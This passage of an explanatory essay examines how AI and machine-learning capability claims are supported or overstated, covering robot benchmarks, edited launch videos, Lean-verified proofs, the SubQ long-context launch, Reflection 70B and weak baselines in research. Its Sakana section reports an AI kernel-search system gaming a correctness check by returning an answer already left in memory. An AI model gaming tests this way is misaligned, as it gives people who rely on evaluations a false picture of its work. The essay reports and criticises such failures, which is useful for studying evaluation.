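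The 2025 winners came ninth in 2026 with a full-success rate of 27.3%, again on the public tests. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) describes how they let GPT-6 Astra control the robot on 14 tasks where their own policy was weak. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit, Astra averaged 0.64 on these tasks and their policy averaged 0.11. But the simulation was paused while Astra was computing, so viewers of the simulated robot would not see the wait. A typical run took about 17 times as long as the same movements would have taken in real time, and cost tens of dollars.

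Other tests from autumn 2026 show a similar mix of strong and absent skills. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers ten simulated tasks. For each task, a model could practise five times and keep its notes before facing ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 runs. It played the toy piano correctly in all ten scenes, which, by the table above, supports a success rate over 74%. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together put only five dishes in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. *RobotWorld* (2026) covers 84 tasks on many kinds of robot, with one attempt at each. GPT-6 Astra completed 16 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 13, but only eight tasks were completed by both.

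Results with physical robots depend heavily on the tasks. On 11 tasks from the public RoboChallenge test, *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports a success rate of 33.6%, compared with 12.7% for π0.5, a widely used policy from the company Physical Intelligence. The AutoLab team ran its policy 20 times on each of 12 tabletop tasks in household settings, and it succeeded in 57.9% of the runs, compared with 26.7% for π0.5. Another team used Claude Opus 5.5 to write robot programs in advance and then ran them without the model. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026), the programs succeeded in 92.1% of trials, with 30 trials on each of eight tasks.

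These percentages are not a reliable way to rank the three systems because each team used different tasks and conditions, as speech laboratories did before 1987. π0.5 itself scored twice as high in one test as in the other. The comparisons with π0.5 within each test are more informative.

There is good evidence that robots are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks across five benchmarks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. A video of the best run on each task would have missed much of this change, because robots could probably do many of the tasks sometimes before they could do them reliably.

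### Two launch videos

Software makers can edit their demonstrations as well. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its new Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about what they were doing. In one scene the person silently made three gestures, and Gemini recognised the game of rock, paper, scissors. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg reported that Google had given the model still images from the footage and typed questions. Google's post for developers gave the real prompt for that scene, which included images of all three gestures and a hint that they were part of a game.

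A note with the video did say that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, replied to critics that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like. If the outputs were real, Gemini could recognise the game from three pictures and a hint. The video suggested that it could do so from live images, without a hint, in a spoken conversation, but the edited scene was not evidence of that.

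In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer, with a video of Devin doing a job from the freelance site Upwork. The programmer Carl Brown compared the video with the customer's request, which was for instructions on running an existing program on a cloud server. Devin did something different, and spent part of the video fixing errors in code it had written. Brown did the requested work in about half an hour, while the times visible in the video suggested that Devin had taken hours.

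Cognition had better evidence than the video. In a technical report that same month, it described testing Devin on 570 real software problems from a public benchmark. Devin solved 79 of them, or 13.9%. The best earlier system had solved about 2% without help choosing which files to edit. This was a large improvement, but Devin still failed on about six of every seven problems.

### When one example is enough

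Chosen examples are weak evidence because readers learn little from them about the attempts they don't see. For some claims, those attempts don't matter. If a program finds two factors of a 300-digit number, anybody can confirm they are correct by multiplying them, even if the program failed a thousand times first.

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Lean, a tool introduced in 2013, lets mathematicians write such proofs. Its small core program tests each step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean reduces the need to keep checking proofs by hand.

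On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). It had 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation. Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both came with Lean versions.

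People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, since Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, they could compare it with a statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described more than a year before the proof. Lean can also list every assumption a proof depends on, so an extra one would be easy to find.

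With that done, no benchmark was needed to establish that the hypothesis was true or that a mathematician working with Claude could prove it. There was even a comparison, because every earlier attempt in 167 years had failed. But one proof does not show how many other problems the same method failed on, or what the successful attempt cost. It is also unclear how much depended on Alpöge, who guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). To measure Claude's own ability, researchers would have to give it many open problems, limit the human help and count the failures.

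A correct proof may also have been published before. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems posed by Paul Erdős that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that the model had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), and Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had found existing publications that contained the solutions. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

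The solutions were not in dispute, and finding them in obscure papers was useful work. Weil's claim was about novelty, which a proof checker cannot test. The timeline on the Lean website lists a proof from the same month that settled Erdős problem 707. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon had found a counterexample to the conjecture and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof. While preparing their paper, they discovered that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős first posed the problem.

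## What happens when a breakthrough is announced before outsiders can test it?

Unlike a formal proof, a new AI model usually doesn't come with everything outsiders need to check it. On 5 May 2026 the Miami start-up Subquadratic announced SubQ, a language model that it said could read far longer texts than rival models at a fraction of the cost. Only customers admitted to a private trial could use it, and the company kept its method secret. Nearly seven months passed before anyone could buy access to one of the company's long-context models.

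### Why long texts are expensive

Language models cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most models are transformers, in which a step called attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of them a list of numbers. It compares a token's query q with the key k of every token so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values v:

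outputᵢ = Σⱼ≤ᵢ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √m)

Here m is the number of entries in each key. A text of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, so 1,000 tokens need 500,500 and 2,000 tokens need 2,001,000. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. In *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues count 8.6 billion comparisons per layer for a text of about 131,000 tokens and 549 billion for about a million, and a model has dozens of layers. FlashAttention, the standard program for this step, saves memory by never storing all the comparisons at once, but it still makes every one of them.

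Most of the weights come out close to zero, so a model could skip nearly all the comparisons if it could identify the ones that matter. If each token in a text of n tokens were compared with only k others, there would be about n × k comparisons, and doubling the length of the text would only double that number. Choosing the k tokens is difficult. A fixed rule, such as using the latest 4,000, would miss a fact on the first page of a long text. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a small "indexer" to choose tokens by their content, but the indexer still scores every pair. Ramirez and colleagues calculate that it uses more compute than the attention step it selects tokens for once the text exceeds about 52,000 tokens, and 16 times as much at a million tokens.

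Subquadratic says that its method, Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA), also uses content to select which parts of the text to attend to, but that the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the text's length. Researchers had wanted this for years, but earlier methods had either lost accuracy or failed to keep the saving in computation.

### The launch

*Introducing SubQ* (Dangel, 2026), the launch post by the company's co-founder, called SubQ the first large language model with a "fully subquadratic architecture". It said that the trial model could read a million tokens, that a research version had handled 12 million, and that the attention step was 52 times as fast as FlashAttention. It also reported that SubQ scored 95.6% on RULER, a set of 13 tasks about finding and combining facts in long texts, against 94.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

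Reporters repeated some of this in stronger or conflicting forms. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the company's claim that SubQ was more than 50 times faster and 50 times less expensive than leading models at a million tokens. Harvey (2026), in *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks*, put the cost at about a fifth of theirs, ten times the cost SiliconANGLE reported, and described the 12-million-token window as native to the product.

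In the launch post, Dangel also compared SubQ with whichever of two Claude models scored lower on each test. On MRCR v2, which asks a model to find several similar items scattered through a long text, he cited Claude Opus 4.7's score of 32.2 and left out the older Opus 4.6's 78.3. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, he compared SubQ's 81.8% with Opus 4.6's 80.8% and left out Opus 4.7's 87.6%. Both omitted scores appear in Subquadratic's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026), a technical page with the same date as the post.

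SubQ had three different MRCR scores. Dangel gave 83 for a research model and 65.9 for the production model, which customers would have been using. The technical page listed 86.2. A third party verified only the 65.9. Either of the higher scores puts SubQ ahead of every rival on the company's list, but 65.9 puts it behind both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which scored 74.

On launch day, the AI researcher Will Depue asked what people could infer from a score of about 82% on SWE-bench. A start-up with $29 million was unlikely to have trained such a capable model from scratch, so a natural inference was that it had adapted someone else's. In posts listed by backlist, Depue also asked "why are you only serving 12M context" if the cost really grew so slowly. Within the day, he had stopped giving the company the benefit of the doubt.

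Ramirez and colleagues gave a partial answer in June. They reported that reducing the computation needed for attention leaves other limits in place. The memory needed for training still grows with the length of the text, and rounding errors became a practical problem above about eight million tokens. They also confirmed that Subquadratic had started from an existing open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), which they did not name, and had replaced its attention.

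Sceptics also remembered that in August 2024 the start-up Magic had announced a model that could read 100 million tokens, and that the public never got to use it.

### What Appen tested

Subquadratic's main answer to the doubts was a set of tests by Appen, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026) published the first results on 11 May in *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel*. They timed SSA and FlashAttention-2, which was released in 2023, on the same Nvidia B200 chip and averaged five runs. With a million tokens, SSA took 381 milliseconds and FlashAttention-2 took 21.4 seconds, 56 times as long.

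The growth in running time matters more than the ratio. When the text became eight times as long, SSA took 7.95 times as long and FlashAttention-2 took 66.55 times as long. This is good evidence that SSA's running time grows in proportion to length, at least between 128,000 and a million tokens, and it supports the central technical claim.

At first, it was unclear how Appen got these times. In an earlier version of the brief, Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh wrote that Appen had access only to Subquadratic's online service, which would not have let it run two attention programs side by side on a chip. The later version adds that Appen reviewed the key code for the timing tests.

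To test accuracy, Appen ran RULER at about 131,000 tokens with 100 samples per task. Claude Opus 4.6, which the launch post had compared with SubQ on RULER, judged some of the answers. SubQ was perfect at finding a single fact. On the hardest task with many similar keys, it found the right one 68% of the time. In Appen's other tests, SubQ scored 86.2 on 100 of the longest MRCR samples and solved 409 of the 500 programming problems, or 81.8%. Opus 4.6's 80.8% corresponds to 404. The brief contains no scores for rival models under Appen's conditions, so the launch post's comparisons rely on rival scores from other sources.

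By June, Subquadratic had a new model, SubQ 1.1 Small. *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) states that Subquadratic had engaged Appen to assess it. The test hid one random identifier in a huge text and asked the model to return it, 50 times at each length. The model scored 100% at one and two million tokens, but the most striking result was 98% at 12 million, or 49 correct answers out of 50. At 95% confidence, that result supports a success rate above about 91%.

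The task is also narrow. An ordinary text search would find the identifier, and a model that finds it may still be unable to compare clauses in a contract of that length. Appen ran the two longest tests on what it calls a "nano variant", but Ramirez and colleagues attribute the results to SubQ 1.1 Small.

The coding score is also hard to interpret. Appen gave the model four attempts at each of 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions, and published a pass@4 of 89.7%, which means the model solved about 946 problems at least once. Its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 22%, if it solved each of those problems exactly once, to 89.7%, if it solved them every time. The model could also have seen the problems in training, because they date from May 2023 to April 2025 and Subquadratic trained it in 2026. The test therefore lacked the advantage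 for which Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani praise LiveCodeBench, which is that it uses problems too new for models to have seen in training.

In both rounds, Appen left out the speed of the whole model, the cost of a typical job, and the scores of the unnamed base model before its conversion. Without those scores, nobody can tell whether the new attention improved, harmed, or did not change the model's performance in science and coding. Ramirez and colleagues concede that they ran no controlled comparison of different designs with the same training. They also withhold the mechanism of SSA as "outside the scope" of their report, so other laboratories could not run that comparison either.

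The team acknowledges in its report that it first used MRCR to choose between versions of the model, but switched to RULER after finding that the versions with the best MRCR scores often did worse on realistic work with contracts and code. A month earlier, the company had called MRCR "closer to the shape of real work" and made it a centrepiece of the launch.

### How much faster is the whole model?

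Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh described the 56-fold speed-up as "end-to-end". Ramirez and colleagues report the same ratio on an older chip, the H100, but for a single attention layer in isolation. SSA does not speed up the rest of a model's computation, which is substantial. The H100 comparison also used an outdated version of FlashAttention; a faster one for that chip had existed since 2024.

If attention takes a share a of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole model becomes faster by a factor of

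S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

With s = 56, the results are:

| Share of time spent on attention | Whole-model speed-up | Limit if attention took no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 8.6 | 10 |
| 95% | 15 | 20 |
| 99% | 36 | 100 |

If attention makes up 50% of the computation, eliminating it entirely could only double the speed. Its share grows with the length of the text. In a plain transformer with layers of width d, processing n tokens takes about 2n²d operations per layer for attention and about 24nd² for everything else, so the two are equal when n = 12d. For a width of 4,096, a common size, that happens at about 49,000 tokens. At a million tokens, attention accounts for about 95% of the operations.

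So the whole model might read a million tokens about 15 times as fast. This estimate is rough because chips perform some operations more efficiently than others and Subquadratic has not disclosed its base model's dimensions. A 15-fold gain would still be a large advance. The advantage disappears at shorter lengths, and Ramirez and colleagues found that SSA only matches the speed of FlashAttention-2 at around 16,000 tokens, or about 12,000 English words. The speed-up applies to reading the input, and a user then has to wait for the model to write its answer.

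The figures for computation were also inconsistent. In the launch post, Dangel wrote that SSA needed "63% less compute", a 2.7-fold saving, while the technical page and Appen both gave 62.8 *times* less. The post's figure made the saving look more than 20 times smaller, which suggests haste more than a plan to deceive.

### SubQ Savant, December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Subquadratic publicly released its next model, SubQ Savant, which reads up to four million tokens. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, asked why the limit was a third of what the company had advertised in May. Alex Whedon, by then chief executive, said customers needed time to get used to such long inputs and the company would collect feedback before going further.

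The comparison below comes from Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). All figures are percentages.

| Test | Savant | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Gemini Hydrogen | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER at 4 million tokens | 92.6 | – | – | – | – |
| AA-LCR, questions on several documents | 84.5 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 84.2 |
| LongBench V2, up to 2 million tokens | 68 | – | – | – | – |
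| Fin-RATE, financial analysis | 52.2 | 64.8 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 46.4 |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 66.4 | 71.0 | 59.9 | – | 66.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 92.4 | 95.6 | 89.6 | 96.8 | 90.5 |

Nine of the 24 cells for competitors are empty, including every one on the two tests with the longest texts. The gap at four million tokens is fair, since the rival models accept only one million. But LongBench V2 also includes texts as short as 8,000 tokens, on which all five models could have been tested. The rivals could also have processed the longer texts with a search tool that picks out relevant passages, as a customer without Savant would.

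The table gives competitors' scores for four tests, and Savant leads on one of them, AA-LCR, by 0.3 points. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) describes a 25-question version of that test that uses about 100,000 tokens per question, a fortieth of what Savant can read. Even when each question is repeated 25 times, that version's margin of error averages 2.6 points either way. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-LCR and GPQA Diamond among its legacy tests. The table supports the claim that Savant is roughly as capable as its rivals' cheaper models. It gives no evidence that Savant reasons better than they do over very long texts, which is what Subquadratic built it for.

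Outsiders can now gather that evidence themselves. Subquadratic's *SubQ Savant* gives a price of $0.10 per million input tokens, so anybody could repeat the 50-question identifier test at four million tokens for about $20. They could also run harder questions and give the same questions to a rival model with a search tool. The price is a twentieth of Sonnet 5.5's, as the company advertises, but only half of GPT-6 Luna's. Outsiders also can't tell from the price what the company spends to serve each request, because start-ups sometimes sell below cost.

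Speed is also easier to check than before. Subquadratic says that Savant produces its first token after 10.28 seconds for a million tokens of input and after 45 seconds for four million. That is 4.4 times as long for four times the text, and these times are for the whole model. If most of the time went to attention that scales quadratically, the wait would be nearly 16 times as long. Customers can time the wait themselves, but they cannot see whether the company assigns more chips to longer requests. They also still cannot test the result at 12 million tokens or examine the mechanism.

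### Methods that rivals published openly

Other companies have worked publicly on attention that needs less compute. In August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8. LMSYS (2026) explains that 69 of its 92 layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size, so compute grows in proportion to the text's length. The summary loses details, so the other 23 layers use full attention, whose compute grows with the square of the length. Because only a quarter of the layers use full attention, SSA's 56-fold advantage over a model that uses it in every layer would shrink to about 14-fold against Qwen3.8.

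The Chinese company Moonshot AI had published a similar hybrid, Kimi Linear, in October 2025. Its researchers trained that model and a full-attention version by the same recipe. They reported that the hybrid performed better and generated text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens. Subquadratic makes a stronger claim for SubQ, that the computation in every layer grows in proportion to the length of the input. But Moonshot offered better evidence, because it ran the comparison that SubQ lacks and released its code and weights, which let others repeat it.

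MiniMax, another Chinese developer, built hybrid models that matched full attention on standard benchmarks but were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning at larger scale. Ramirez and colleagues recount that MiniMax went back to full attention for its next model. A search for one identifier would probably not have exposed that weakness, so the missing long-text comparisons matter a great deal for Savant.

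### Reflection 70B and the AI CUDA Engineer

Two earlier announcements were discredited much faster because their makers had released something to test. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, introduced Reflection 70B as the world's top open-source model. It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with extra training to notice and correct its own mistakes. Shumer said it scored 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Scale AI, found this surprising because more than 1% of the official answers were probably wrong, so a model that solved every problem correctly should have scored lower.

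Artificial Analysis tested the released weights within days and found them worse than the Llama model that Shumer had started from. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private version, which did better, but they could not see which model was running. Users found signs that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied this. In October Chaudhary published the data, the code and corrected scores. A bug in the scoring program had inflated the original results on two math benchmarks. The GSM8K score fell to 95.2%, and the score on the harder MATH benchmark fell from 79.7% to 70.8%.

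In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. Sakana reported that the kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used software library. It published the kernels, and within about a day outsiders had rerun some of them. They found that one kernel, reported to be about 150 times as fast as PyTorch, was three times slower.

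The test was flawed because it first computed the correct answer with PyTorch and left it in the chip's memory. Some kernels were then given the same memory for their own output, so they could do almost no work, return the answer already there, and pass the correctness check very quickly. The system was searching for kernels that scored as fast and correct, so it found the flaw without anyone intending it to. Sakana acknowledged the error and later published a stricter benchmark. Some of the kernels were really faster, but the headline range also included results from kernels that did not do the required computation.

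### What overclaiming costs

Some of the harm falls on people who try to use the result. Developers downloaded Reflection 70B and spent days working out why it performed so badly. A company that plans a product around a 12-million-token window has to redesign it if the window turns out to be four million.

News reports can also credit a new model with an older model's results. On 3 December 2026, the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 published *美國 AI 新創推 Savant 模型 支援 400 萬 Token 超長上下文*, which lists a 56-fold speed-up and 81.8% on SWE-bench among Savant's results. Subquadratic had published both figures in May for a different model, and its table for Savant does not include SWE-bench.

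Overclaiming can also hurt the claimant, especially when the work is good. The Next Web reports that SubQ's launch drew comparisons with Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, although independent results later backed much of the claim. Appen's timings would have been impressive even if labelled "for one attention layer". After the launch, sceptics had reason to doubt even the sound numbers. Frequent overclaiming may also turn sponsors against a whole field, as happened with machine translation in the 1960s.

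### The case for announcing early

Start-ups have good reasons to announce a result before the evidence is complete. They need money, staff and customers to finish the work, and all three are hard to attract in secret. Subquadratic could also argue that a full description of SSA would let much larger companies copy it within weeks. Early users also provide information that a laboratory cannot. Whedon told Dotson that the companies Subquadratic works with typically give models only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens even when a million would fit, so they have to learn what a longer window is good for. Subquadratic says it is refining Savant with 20 of these companies.

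Early publication can also speed up correction. Outsiders found Sakana's error in about a day because they had the kernels, and they used Reflection's weights to find its problem within a week. Neither company would have learned as much by keeping its results private for another six months. This argument is strongest when an announcement includes something to test, and SubQ's launch included very little.

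Keeping the method secret does not excuse the other problems with that launch. Using mostly numbers it already had, Subquadratic could have withheld SSA and still listed both Claude models on both tests, led with the production model's score of 65.9, and timed a whole request.

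## Is the new method better, or was the old one run badly?

Subquadratic left Claude Opus 4.6's higher score out of its launch post, but readers could look it up elsewhere. A weak baseline is harder to notice than a missing one, because the table includes the old method but shows a lower score than it could have reached. The new method then looks like an advance, even though nobody has seriously tried to get good results from the old one.

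Researchers may tune their own method for weeks but run the old one with its default settings. They may give the old method less computing power, or use an outdated version of it, as Subquadratic did with FlashAttention. They may also leave out a simple method that would have beaten theirs. All of this can happen without bad faith, because researchers know their own method best and have little reason to keep improving a baseline they have already beaten.

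### How tuning alone can produce a gain

Most learning methods have hyperparameters, settings that people choose before training starts. Suppose a research group has a new way to train the receipt reader from the earlier example. The old and new methods each have one hyperparameter with six plausible values. These are their scores on receipts that the group keeps for choosing settings:

| Setting | Old method | New method |
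|---|---|---|
| A (default) | 84% | 83% |
| B | 85% | 86% |
| C | 88% | 85% |
| D | 86% | 88% |
| E | 82% | 87% |
| F | 79% | 84% |

The group tries all six settings with its new method, picks D, and runs the old method only at its default. It reports 88% for the new method and 84% for the old. If it had tried all six settings with the old method too, both would have reached 88%. Running both methods at setting D would still show a false gain of two points, because the old method does best at a different setting.

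The more settings a group tries for only one method, the larger the false gain. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores at different settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the best of six settings will score about 2.5 points above the mean, and the best of 20 about 3.7 points above it. A group that tries 20 settings for one method and one for the other will therefore report an average gain of about 3.7 points, even though the methods are equally good.

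### Better scores already on record

Sometimes a baseline scores lower than the same method did in someone else's paper. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) measures how often this happens in graph learning, which deals with networks such as molecules or research papers that cite one another. Ritzert used language models to collect 27,723 results on 111 datasets from the results tables of 885 peer-reviewed papers, then checked whether another paper reported a better score for the same method on the same dataset.

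In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly worse than in results already reported elsewhere. The share is so high partly because a paper is counted even if only one number in a large table is low. Of the individual results Ritzert could compare, 16.8% were significantly worse than an earlier score for the same method.

The test for "significantly better" depended on whether the two papers reported standard deviations. If both did, Ritzert used Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than the variation between runs would explain. If only one did, the other paper's score had to fall outside that paper's 95% confidence interval. If neither did, any difference counted as significant. About one paper in five gives no standard deviations, so some of these gaps may be trivial.

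Many of the gaps were large, though. Ritzert measured them as

share of the gap closed = |reported score − best known score for the method| / |reported score − best score on the dataset|

Suppose one paper reports 80% for a baseline, another reports 84% for the same method, and the record on that dataset is 88%. Using the better score closes half of the baseline's gap to the record. In 38.5% of the cases, using the better score closed at least half of the gap. On one dataset of peptides (short chains of amino acids), a simple graph network holds the record, although the paper that introduced the benchmark reported a much lower score for it. That low score had made newer graph transformers look better than they were.

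Some papers also lacked a simple method for comparison. Cornell, a small dataset of linked web pages, is often used to test methods that learn from links. In 57.3% of the papers with results on Cornell, every such method scored below the best known result for a plain neural network that ignores the links.

Ritzert's figures are approximate. Researchers sometimes add features to a method without renaming it, so two results under one name may not be comparable. In ten papers that Ritzert checked by hand, the software found only 64% of the results, although 99% of those it extracted were correct. The best score in the literature may also be partly due to luck. Even so, low baselines were less common on a group of datasets with a public leaderboard, where the best scores are easy to look up. Some low baselines may therefore occur because researchers didn't check the best published scores.

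### Neural networks against slow solvers

Engineers predict the flow of air or water by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities change in space and time. Standard solvers divide space into a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate answer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce approximate answers more quickly.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article up to April 2023 that compared the speed of a neural network at solving an equation with that of a standard solver. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard solver. They then checked those 76 against two rules. The two programs had to be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard solver had to be efficient for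 the equation. Sixty of the articles (79%) broke at least one rule.

The first rule matters because researchers often train a network on answers from a very precise solver and then compare its speed with that solver's. The network's answers are less accurate, and the solver would also be faster on a coarser grid. McGreivy and Hakim point out that, by this kind of comparison, a solver run on a coarse grid could be orders of magnitude faster than the same solver run on a fine one.

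McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The standard solver did better in seven, and the networks kept an advantage in three. In the most cited article, the speed-up fell from up to 1,000 times to seven times, which is still useful. In the second most cited, a network that had seemed 24 times faster than the standard solver turned out to be ten times slower. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose well-known articles on simple problems, so their ten cases do not show how often the standard solver would do better across the field.

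McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence that researchers leave out unfavourable comparisons. Specialists already knew that physics-informed neural networks, a popular type, are slower than standard solvers at these problems. In a random sample of 60 articles about these networks, only 8% mentioned their speed relative to standard solvers in the abstract, and only 12% mentioned it anywhere. Among the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard solvers, 80% put the comparison in the abstract. Some researchers may have thought the slowness was too well known to mention, but newcomers who read only the abstracts would get far too favourable a view of the field.

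Other fields had similar surprises earlier. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural networks for recommending products or films. The researchers could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods, such as recommending what similar customers had liked, often beat six of those. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang and colleagues at Google, 2021) tested many proposed improvements to the transformer in one shared program and found that most made no meaningful difference.

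### Is there a faster way to train than AdamW?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. At each step, the program computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into adjustments. The usual choice for language models has been AdamW:

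w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

Here w is a weight, m is a running average of its recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. People choose the learning rate η, which sets the step size, and the weight decay λ, which pulls weights towards zero.

AdamW computes the update for each weight separately, whereas Muon, an optimiser from 2024, computes the update for a whole matrix of weights at once. Muon takes the matrix of averaged gradients, M = UΣVᵀ, in which Σ holds the strengths of the different directions of change, and replaces it with approximately UVᵀ, so that every direction has the same strength. Shampoo and SOAP also work on whole matrices. All three do more calculation per step than AdamW but are designed to need fewer steps.

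A much faster optimiser would save AI companies a great deal of money, and researchers have often claimed to have one. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) list ten optimisers that were reported to be faster than AdamW, eight of them twice as fast. They found that several of the papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, which is as large as the speed-up claimed for most of the new optimisers.

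An earlier case began in 2019, when the developers of an optimiser called LAMB reported that it beat Adam, AdamW's predecessor, at training a language model on very large batches of text. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) found that Adam, when tuned again, scored better than LAMB had in the same number of training steps.

Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rivals equally thoroughly. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated the process until nothing helped. They did not give every optimiser the same settings, because the best ones can differ widely. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion. They then measured

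speed-up = D(AdamW) / D(new optimiser)

where D is the amount of training text an optimiser needs to reach a given loss. No speed-up was higher than 1.4. Muon and SOAP were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on small models, but only 1.1 times as fast on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. From this trend, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion.

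Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, also suspected that poor tuning explained this decline, but in their case poor tuning of the new optimisers. Tuning a large model thoroughly takes too much compute, so researchers tune small models and extrapolate. Qiu and colleagues worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a model grows. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters under these rules, but the advantage quickly vanished when the wrong rules were used.

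Small tuning errors matter this much because loss falls very slowly as computation increases. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a roughly 40% difference in computation. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings for their largest model from smaller ones, and checked them with a full search only for AdamW. They may therefore have undertuned Muon at that size, the reverse of the fault they had found in other papers.

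Tests of larger models also favour the new optimisers. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, some on trillions of tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW, and they still worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. This is evidence against the prediction that Muon would fall behind at seven billion parameters. The size of the gain is less certain, because the team set learning rates by matching the typical size of the optimisers' adjustments, a shortcut that Qiu and colleagues had criticised.

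### The AlgoPerf competition

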